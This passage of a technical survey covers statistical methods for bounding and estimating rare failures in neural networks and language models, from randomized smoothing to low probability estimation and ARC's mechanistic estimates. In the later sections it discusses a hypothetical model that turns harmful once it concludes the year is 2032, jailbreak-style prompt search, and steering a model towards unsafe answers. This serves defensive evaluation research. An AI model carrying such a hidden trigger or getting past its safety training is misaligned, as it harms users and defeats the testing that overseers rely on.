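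Testers can also undermine a bound by choosing which results to report. If a network's failure rate is just above 0.03%, a test of 10,000 inputs has about a 5% chance of finding no failures. A tester who keeps drawing new batches until one has no failures has a 64% chance of getting such a batch within 20 attempts, and a bound computed from that batch alone would be too low. Retraining a network on its failures and then rerunning the same inputs is also misleading, because the new network has already learned from them.

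Testers can correct for multiple attempts by dividing the permitted error among them. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this correction to the choice among several sets of instructions for a judge that has to block attacks. For each set, it computes a Clopper-Pearson limit on the share of attacks the judge misses, with the permitted error divided by the number of sets. Choosing among 20 sets takes only about twice as many trials without a miss as testing one.

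The hardest assumption to meet is usually that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Sidrane and colleagues warn that safety claims "fall apart" if the sampling distribution is even slightly wrong. Suppose testing gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, but 1% of real requests are of a kind that the test never included. The network could fail on all of those requests, so its failure rate in use could be as high as 1.03%.

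*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured what happens when new inputs come from a different source than the sample. The models rated their own confidence and passed on questions when it was too low. The researchers used ARC, a set of science questions, to choose a confidence threshold meant to keep wrong answers below 20%. When they applied that threshold to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the error rate on the questions the models answered was almost 50% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 21% for Qwen2.5-14B. A larger sample of ARC questions wouldn't have shown how either model would do on TruthfulQA.

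### Testing a threshold instead of estimating the rate

A developer may only need to know whether the failure rate is below some threshold, and checking this can take far fewer samples than estimating the rate precisely. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a tool called PROVERO. Unlike NPAQ, the counter for binarized networks described in the previous section, PROVERO only has to run the network, so it works with networks of any design.

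The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the true rate p is at most θ, PROVERO returns yes with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is above θ + η, it returns no with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

The obvious approach is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare it with the threshold. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the standard formula requires 55 million samples. That is wasteful if p is really 0.3, because a much rougher estimate would do. PROVERO therefore starts with cheap tests. Each one compares two rates, θ₁ and a higher one θ₂, and takes

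N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

samples. Comparing 0.15 with 0.25 takes about 870 samples at δ = 0.01, while comparing 0.1 with 0.101 takes 4.6 million. If p is 0.3, the failure rate in the cheap test will almost certainly be too high for a true rate of 0.15 or less, so PROVERO can answer no. If a test is inconclusive, PROVERO halves the gap between the two rates and tries again, alternating between tests that could justify a yes and tests that could justify a no. It runs the most expensive test only if all the others fail to settle the question. In this example, it needs 4,246 samples.

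Stopping at the first decisive test would normally be a form of selective reporting. PROVERO corrects for this by dividing δ by the largest number of tests it could run.

Baluta and colleagues tested 38 image classifiers, checking how many slightly altered copies of an image each one classified differently from the original. Five were large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The formal verifier ERAN ran out of time on all five, but PROVERO gave an answer in more than 98% of cases, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image.

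A yes from PROVERO establishes only that the failure rate p is at most θ + η, which can be well above the threshold θ. In one set of tests, θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so the limit was 0.0011. A run of 4,185 samples with no failures would establish the same limit with 99% confidence, whereas PROVERO used about 80,000 samples on average. The extra samples let it answer reliably even when there are a few failures. If p were exactly 0.0001, about a third of all runs of 4,185 samples would contain at least one failure.

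PROVERO samples alterations at random, while an attacker looks for the worst one, but Baluta and colleagues argue that the results of the two methods are related. For each image, they found the largest alteration size at which fewer than about one in 1,000 random alterations changed the answer. They compared this with the size of the smallest alteration that projected gradient descent found to change the answer, and the average correlation was 0.86. PROVERO is therefore useful for comparing how hard networks are to attack, but a low share of failures doesn't prove that there are none.

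Later tools use other statistical methods. *PRoA* (2022) uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that stays valid when the tester decides during sampling when to stop. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) offers two methods and tests both on a small network whose output had to stay within 20,000 of zero with probability 0.999. One method estimates the whole distribution of distances from zero and needed 3,800,452 samples. The other uses only the largest distance in the sample and needed 12,510, although the exact formula for zero failures shows that 6,905 would have been enough. The larger sample supported a limit of about 770 from zero for 99.9% of outputs, while the smaller one supported a limit of only about 16,200.

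Some verifiers bound the failure rate with certainty instead of with a stated confidence. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to find the border between safe and unsafe inputs, then computes a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. Sidrane and colleagues studied a network that works out a robot's position from two noisy distance measurements. They proved that its error in each direction stays below 4 feet as long as neither measurement is off by more than three standard deviations. If the noise follows the assumed normal distribution, the proof covers 99.46% of cases. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits the problem into cases as a formal verifier does, but estimates some of the probabilities by sampling, so its answer holds only with a stated confidence.

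### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can support a guarantee about every input in a region if the developer changes the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify an image x, g considers what f would answer on noisy copies of x and returns the most likely class:

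g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + ε) = c], where ε ∼ N(0, σ²I)

This notation means that each pixel value receives its own random amount of noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most likely class has probability at least p_A and every other class has probability at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

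The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, because a normal variable has a 98.9% chance of falling below the value 2.29 standard deviations above its average. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f assigns 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies to the same class. The one-sided 99.9% Clopper-Pearson lower limit for p_A is about 0.989, so R is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 can turn one value from black to white or change 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. With 99.9% confidence, no change smaller than R can alter g's answer, even if an attacker chooses it.

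This works because moving the image slightly produces a cloud of noisy copies that overlaps the old one, so the probability of the most likely class can only fall gradually. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible classifier f and showed that after a move of distance d, the probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. The probability can't drop to one half until d reaches R. In the example, it is still at least 90% after a move of 0.5.

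The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g, so the underlying network f can still give wrong answers at individual points inside the region. Because g can't be computed exactly, the software estimates its answer from noisy copies of the input and abstains when the result is too close to call. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can sometimes make it abstain with a change smaller than the guaranteed radius R.

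Noise also makes images harder to recognise. The table gives results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Radius | σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) discusses later results suggesting that smoothed classifiers can't avoid this trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

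Taking more samples increases the radius very slowly. Even if all n copies receive the same class, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n), which gives a radius of about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 4.35σ with a million. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed the method's main weakness.

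Researchers have also adapted smoothing to language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a system will still detect a harmful prompt after an attacker changes a limited number of tokens or adds a short suffix. For each configuration of the system, the researchers certified 50 prompts, using a million samples per prompt. Certifying all the configurations took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence on its own, so if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong could be as high as 39%.

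## How can the frequency of a failure be estimated when no sample contains it?

A million trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in 400,000 or one in a trillion. For a service that answers a billion requests a day, the first rate means 2,500 failures a day and the second about one every three years. To distinguish such rates, researchers either make failures artificially common and correct for this afterwards, or measure how close the network comes to failing and extrapolate.

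### Once in a billion inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. It starts from a network M, an input distribution D that someone has defined exactly, and a test C that returns 1 if an output has some unwanted property and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x ∼ D

when this probability is too small to show up in an affordable sample.

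Wu and Hilton studied a simple version in which a network always outputs its highest-scoring token and "fails" when that token is a target chosen in advance, such as "tree". The targets are harmless and stand in for outputs that a developer would want to prevent. The networks are transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight input distributions resemble material such as hexadecimal strings, Python code, and English or Spanish words, but each token is drawn independently, so the text makes no sense.

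To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each network on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. In a random sample of that size, even the most common target would appear less than once on average.

### Making the failure more common

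Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose the input is six random digits and the network fails only on 777777, which has a probability of one in a million. A tester changes the odds so that each digit is a 7 half the time and the other nine digits share the other half equally. The failing input now appears about once in 64 draws, 15,625 times as often as before, so the tester counts each appearance as 1/15,625 of a failure. In 6,400 draws there will be about 100 failures, which count as about 0.0064 of a failure in total. Dividing that by 6,400 gives an estimate of about one in a million.

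In general, if p(x) is the probability of an input under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one,

Pr[failure] = E[F(x) · p(x)/q(x)], where x ∼ q

Here F(x) is 1 if the network fails on x and 0 otherwise, and E stands for the average. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions, as long as q gives every failing input some chance of appearing.

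In the digit example, the tester already knew which input fails. Wu and Hilton's methods have to use gradients to find which inputs favour the target token. A gradient shows approximately how much the target's score would change if the token at a given position were replaced with a different one.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the odds at each position separately:

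qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token) · e^(sᵢ(token)/T)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", sᵢ is the token's average effect at position i on the target's score, and T controls how much the new distribution differs from the old one. The average effects depend on which inputs the method draws, so it repeatedly draws a batch, updates the effects and adjusts the distribution. Because the method treats each position separately, it can't represent a rule such as "the last two tokens must match".

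Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) weights whole inputs by e^(target's score/T). There are too many inputs to compute their exact probabilities under this weighting, so the method samples them with a random walk. At each step it proposes replacing one token, using the gradient to favour replacements likely to raise the score, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input as often as the weighting requires. The proposals are adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that get past a language model's safety training.

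### Recombining activations

Both search methods return zero if they never find an input that produces the target token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can give a positive estimate without finding one. It runs the network on 65,536 random inputs and saves the activations just before the final step, which turns them into token scores. It then splits each input's activations into two components, a and b. Component a lies along a single direction, roughly that of the smallest change to typical activations that would make the target token score highest, and b is everything else. QLD pairs every a with every b, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and calculates the share in which the target token scores highest, using sorting to avoid checking each combination.

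For example, suppose the target wins only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is large on one input in 10,000, independently of the other. The probability that both are large is 10⁻⁸, so a sample of 65,536 inputs almost certainly contains no such case. But it will contain about 6.6 large values of a and 6.6 large values of b. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives about 43 winning combinations out of 4.3 billion, which is the correct 10⁻⁸. If the target depended on a alone, recombining the values would be no better than ordinary sampling.

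The estimate is only right if a and b are independent. QLD rescales the activations so that a and b are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though the number determines the square. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) gives an example in which assuming independence causes a very large error. To estimate the number of valid Sudoku grids, it counts the grids in which every 3 × 3 box is correct and treats the row and column rules as independent. This gives about 15,000 grids, but there are about 7 × 10²¹.

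Hilton (2025) explained in a talk about this work, *Low probability estimation*, that QLD grew out of an attempt to fit a normal distribution to the scores. The normal curve fitted most of the data but not the tails, which matter most for rare events. Splitting the activations in two turned out to be the useful part of the attempt. Wu and Hilton kept a simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, as a baseline, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

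### How accurate were the estimates?

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability / estimate

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives averages over the eight distributions. The constant guess is the best single number for all target tokens. It represents ordinary sampling, which would return zero for nearly all of them.

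| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did best, and QLD clearly beat the constant guess. ITGIS had the lowest loss on the smallest network and MHIS on the other two, probably because tokens interact more in larger networks. Results varied a lot between distributions. For the four-layer network, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on one type of prompt and 2.30 on another. Many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton take this as a sign that QLD's independence assumption was the main problem.

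### A new evaluation reverses the ranking

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and the search methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate x through a formula, axᶜ + b, before scoring it, and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that choosing these numbers requires the true probabilities, which a real user wouldn't have. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment:

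B(q | p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

In this formula, q is the true probability, p is the estimate, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the result finite. α determines which errors the loss penalizes more. At 1.5, it penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor about equally, while at 2 it closely follows Itakura–Saito and penalizes underestimates more heavily. The researchers also weight the losses so that an error by a given factor adds about the same loss however rare the failure is.

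Parulekar and Liu also introduce GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs and keeps the 40% in which the target token is closest to being the model's top prediction. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, changes each copy at random without letting its score fall below the lowest score kept, and repeats the selection. If the target token takes 23 rounds to become the top prediction, the estimate is about 0.4²³, or 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Webb and colleagues had used this splitting technique on the inputs of image classifiers, but text is harder to change in small steps, so GA-AMLS applies it to activations.

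They tested all the methods on Wu and Hilton's networks and distributions, after correcting an error in the public QLD code that had made QLD look worse. The table shows the average loss with α = 1.5. An estimate that is off by a factor of 10 gives a loss of about 3, a factor of 100 about 16, and a factor of 1,000 about 59.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |
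| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |

Importance sampling now comes last, because without the adjustment its zeros count as enormous underestimates. The size of those underestimates depends on the choice of ε, so the exact figures for ITGIS and MHIS don't mean much. But the zeros are a real problem, because a developer who gets one from either method can't tell whether the probability is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹².

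The best method also depends on which errors matter most. With α at 2, QLD had the lowest loss on all three networks. Its losses were 8, 2,017 and 857, compared with 670, about 20,500 and 4,547 for GA-AMLS. QLD tends to overestimate, so it avoids the heavy penalty for underestimates. It could suit a developer who would rather investigate false alarms than miss a real danger.

GA-AMLS's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion reference runs contain only about four cases, so the "true" value has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the least reliable reference values, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently with α at 1.5, but it kept its lead when they gave the rarest remaining targets extra weight. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target, and three to seven times as long as the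 search methods.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

A failure can also be rare among the answers to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked its highest-scoring token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests had at least one harmful answer.

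The researchers used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They made this version by taking the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and safe examples and adding it to the model's activations as it wrote. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. A harmful answer that the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counted as a thousandth of a harmful answer. To keep the two versions from differing too much, the researchers could mix in the original model's choices or switch back to it partway through an answer.

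This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing answers from the original model. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The failures are whole answers rather than single tokens, as in Wu and Hilton's work, so the method is closer to a practical safety test. But it requires access to the weights, and its estimates include the judge's mistakes. Angell and colleagues also report probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which are too small to check against their comparison samples of 10,000 answers.

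The estimates were very sensitive to wording. The researchers had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request about spreading hostility towards foreigners, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rephrasing that gave the highest estimate. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts with the same meaning.

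### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Developers usually want to know how a model will behave over a very large number of different queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a small sample. They score each query by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than as a pass or fail. A thousand queries may produce no failures, but their elicitation probabilities can still show that some were much more likely to fail than others.

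Suppose that in a small test, the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from −8 to −4 as queries become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², or 1%, and one in 100,000 will reach 10%.

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

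A higher p gives a higher ψ. They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries S(ψ) that exceed a given score falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. A score that only one query in n exceeds has S(ψ) = 1/n, so

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

where a is negative. The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

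The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many random values approaches one of three types. For the type called Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with the way language models improve during training, and they check it against data. They haven't proved that elicitation probabilities must behave this way.

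In their main test, a language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured the probability that a Claude model would answer each query with one specific harmful sentence, which software can calculate without generating any answers. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest of these probabilities among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten) because some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Forecasts improved with larger samples, and 86% of those made for 90,000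 queries from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten.

Defining harm as one fixed sentence is narrow, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of information. Their estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They left out substances for which the small sample already contained a query that produced this information at least half the time.

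Danger can also build up from many unlikely failures. If a model receives one answer's worth of risk from each of n queries, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the failure, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Forecasts of this overall probability from 1,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

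Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm for 7,725 reworded requests, then used 30% of them to predict the highest probabilities among the rest. They report that the predictions were accurate. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most of the held-out queries were new versions of requests already in the sample. Predicting the response to these is easier than predicting the response to new kinds of request.

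### Failures the estimate never sees

None of these methods gives a useful upper limit on the failure rate. In the six-digit example, suppose the network also fails on 333333, so the true failure rate is two in a million. The altered odds make 3s less common, so 333333 appears only about once in 34 million draws. Nearly every run of 6,400 draws will miss it and give an estimate of about one in a million. If a run does include it, that failure counts as 34 failures and raises the estimate to about 0.5%. These rare jumps keep the estimate correct on average, but a tester who repeats the procedure ten times will almost certainly get ten similar answers, all about half the true rate.

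If an estimate of the failure rate is unbiased and can't be negative, then by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true rate. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower confidence limit on the failure rate. No matching rule gives the upper limit that a safety claim needs.

Sometimes no practical search can find a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding such an input.

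Methods that extrapolate have a different weakness, because they depend on the shape of a tail from which they have few samples. GA-AMLS needs a model of which activations are plausible, and Parulekar and Liu tried several on 12 target tokens in the hexadecimal distribution. The share of estimates that were more than 1,000 times too low was zero with the heaviest tails, 8% with their standard setting, and 92% with a normal distribution. The method can also reach activations that no real input produces, so Parulekar and Liu describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

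The forecasts from extreme values can fail in the same way. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model abandon its safety training. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect the phrase's effect. The straight line could fit those scores perfectly and its forecast could still be far too low. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

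### Lowering the estimate during training

An estimate can be useful in training without being a guarantee. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a network fail and train it to handle them correctly. Wu and Hilton point out that training a network to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, since the estimate comes from failing inputs that the search has found. Low probability estimation is more general because a method such as QLD can give a positive estimate for training to reduce even when no failing input has been found. For this reason, Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use activations, although importance sampling did better in their tests.

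Hilton's talk gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something harmful. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. With a good estimator, the testers wouldn't need to produce a convincing article. They could randomise the details they were unsure about, so that the distribution might include a convincing combination. If the estimator detected three units in the network that each check one detail, and that the harmful behaviour starts when all three are active, it could assign that behaviour a probability even though no tested article had activated all three. Training could then remove the behaviour.

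No existing method can do this in a real language model. QLD analyses only the last step of the computation, and Hilton hopes for methods that also follow the structure of the earlier layers. Testers would also still have to choose a distribution broad enough to include the trigger. When an audience member asked how anyone would think of the right one, Hilton suggested randomising as many details as possible.

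Wu's thesis includes a small test of training on such estimates. Wu trained small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, to raise an estimate of their own accuracy calculated from their weights. This often led to higher accuracy than training with the standard loss. The goal was to improve average accuracy, not to remove a rare failure. With a rare failure, there is also a risk that training lowers the estimated failure rate without making the failure less common. This could happen if the estimator assumes that two quantities are independent and training makes them depend on each other in a way the estimator can't detect.

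## Can reasoning from the weights predict average behaviour better than sampling?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group where Hilton works, drops the worst-case assumptions that make compact proofs vacuous. Its researchers use a network's weights to calculate a best guess, called a mechanistic estimate, of the network's average behaviour. Unlike a proof, this estimate can be too high, so ARC judges it by whether it is closer to the truth than sampling (averaging over random runs) with the same amount of computation.

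### Deducing an average instead of measuring it

Suppose a single ReLU unit receives a random number Z from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Calculus gives the unit's average output exactly:

E[ReLU(Z)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Running the unit on 10,000 random inputs would give an average with a typical error of about 0.006. Reducing that error to 0.00005 would take about 136 million runs.

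The advantage can be much larger for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a program that checks a model's outputs and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that the three are independent. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million. But if the conditions had a common cause, they might always occur together, and an alarm would then be a trillion times more likely.

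ARC uses the term "heuristic argument" for reasoning that starts by presuming quantities are independent and revises the estimate whenever someone points out a connection. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, where each x is a random bit. Each part is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a 1/16 probability that the circuit outputs 1. Both parts use x₂, and accounting for this raises the estimate to the correct value of 1/8.

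ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC offers the rule of thumb that a mechanistic estimate should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer's example is the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. A sampling estimate of the average score is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate presumes that the unchecked scores sum to zero, so it is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

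Mechanistic estimators may run the network on some inputs, even randomly chosen ones, as long as they don't draw conclusions about other inputs from the results alone. This rule means ignoring real evidence, because a random sample is informative about the average. ARC is betting that a method that has to find the reason for an average will also work where sampling provides no information, as with very rare failures.

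### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling if they have a good enough description of the network. The first version is as follows. For every network design M there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π, such that for every tolerance ε

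(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)]

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² random runs. G must be mechanistic and may use about as much computation as those runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, G must be as accurate as an average over 10,000 runs, using about the same amount of computation.

The explanation π, also called advice, is a string that describes the network's structure in a form a program can use. It can be about as long as the list of weights, and it doesn't have to be readable by people. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50%. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output. If π includes this fact, G can check all 1,024 patterns of those bits and get the exact answer. An average of 1,024 random runs would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points.

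If G could handle only 512 of the 1,024 patterns, it would have to guess 50% for the others, and its error would be only slightly smaller than sampling's. This is why the principle is limited to matching sampling in general. ARC expects much better results on highly structured networks, which should include trained ones.

The first version has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by splitting the input into a random part x and a context c, which nobody picks until π is complete. G must then estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c:

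E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

For a language model, c might be a document and x a question about it. There are too many documents for π to list an answer for each, so π has to describe something general about the model. The requirement applies on average over contexts because a context could be a program for the network to run, and no explanation written in advance could cover every program.

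A good explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second program builds π while the network trains and takes about as long as the training. ARC thinks avoiding catastrophe would easily justify doubling the cost of training.

Nobody has proved any of these versions in general. By the end of 2025, ARC had matched sampling on several problems with random ingredients, such as estimating how often a random set of logical clauses is satisfied. It had also made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where training changes only the second layer.

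### Following a distribution through the layers

The ReLU calculation above covers one unit whose input has a known distribution. In a deep network, each layer changes the distribution that the next layer receives. ARC tracks these changes with cumulant propagation, a method it introduced in 2022.

Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means of the individual quantities. The second-order ones are their variances and covariances, where a covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high at the same time. The general definition uses averages of products. The average of a product is a sum with one term for each way of dividing its factors into groups, and each term multiplies together the cumulants (written κ) of its groups. For two factors, this gives

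E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

Third-order cumulants can detect patterns among three quantities that don't appear in any pair of them. Let X and Y be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, but the product XYZ is always 1, and their third-order cumulant is also 1. For a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so the higher orders measure how far a distribution is from normal.

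The calculation starts with the inputs. If they are independent standard normal numbers, their means are 0, their variances are 1 and every other cumulant is 0. Multiplying by a layer's weights W turns means μ and covariances Σ into Wμ and WΣWᵀ, with no approximation. The activation function is harder. The simplest approach treats each unit's total as normal, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ just calculated, and uses the formula

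E[ReLU] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t. The covariance of two units' outputs is roughly the covariance of their totals multiplied by each unit's probability of being on. The same steps then repeat for the next layer.

The totals are not exactly normal, so treating them as normal introduces some error. Suppose a second-layer ReLU receives ReLU(Z₁) − ReLU(Z₂), where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Treating that difference as normal gives an average output of 0.329, but the true value is 0.282. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. The method works best on wide networks because their totals are closer to normal. With 256 such ReLU inputs of equal weight, half added and half subtracted, the uncorrected estimate is off by only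 about 0.04%.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cumulants of any order K. The extended method replaces the activation function with the polynomial that fits it best for normally distributed inputs. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, if every ordering counts separately. A "factorized" version of the algorithm stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly, which takes less computation in wide networks and gives the same answer.

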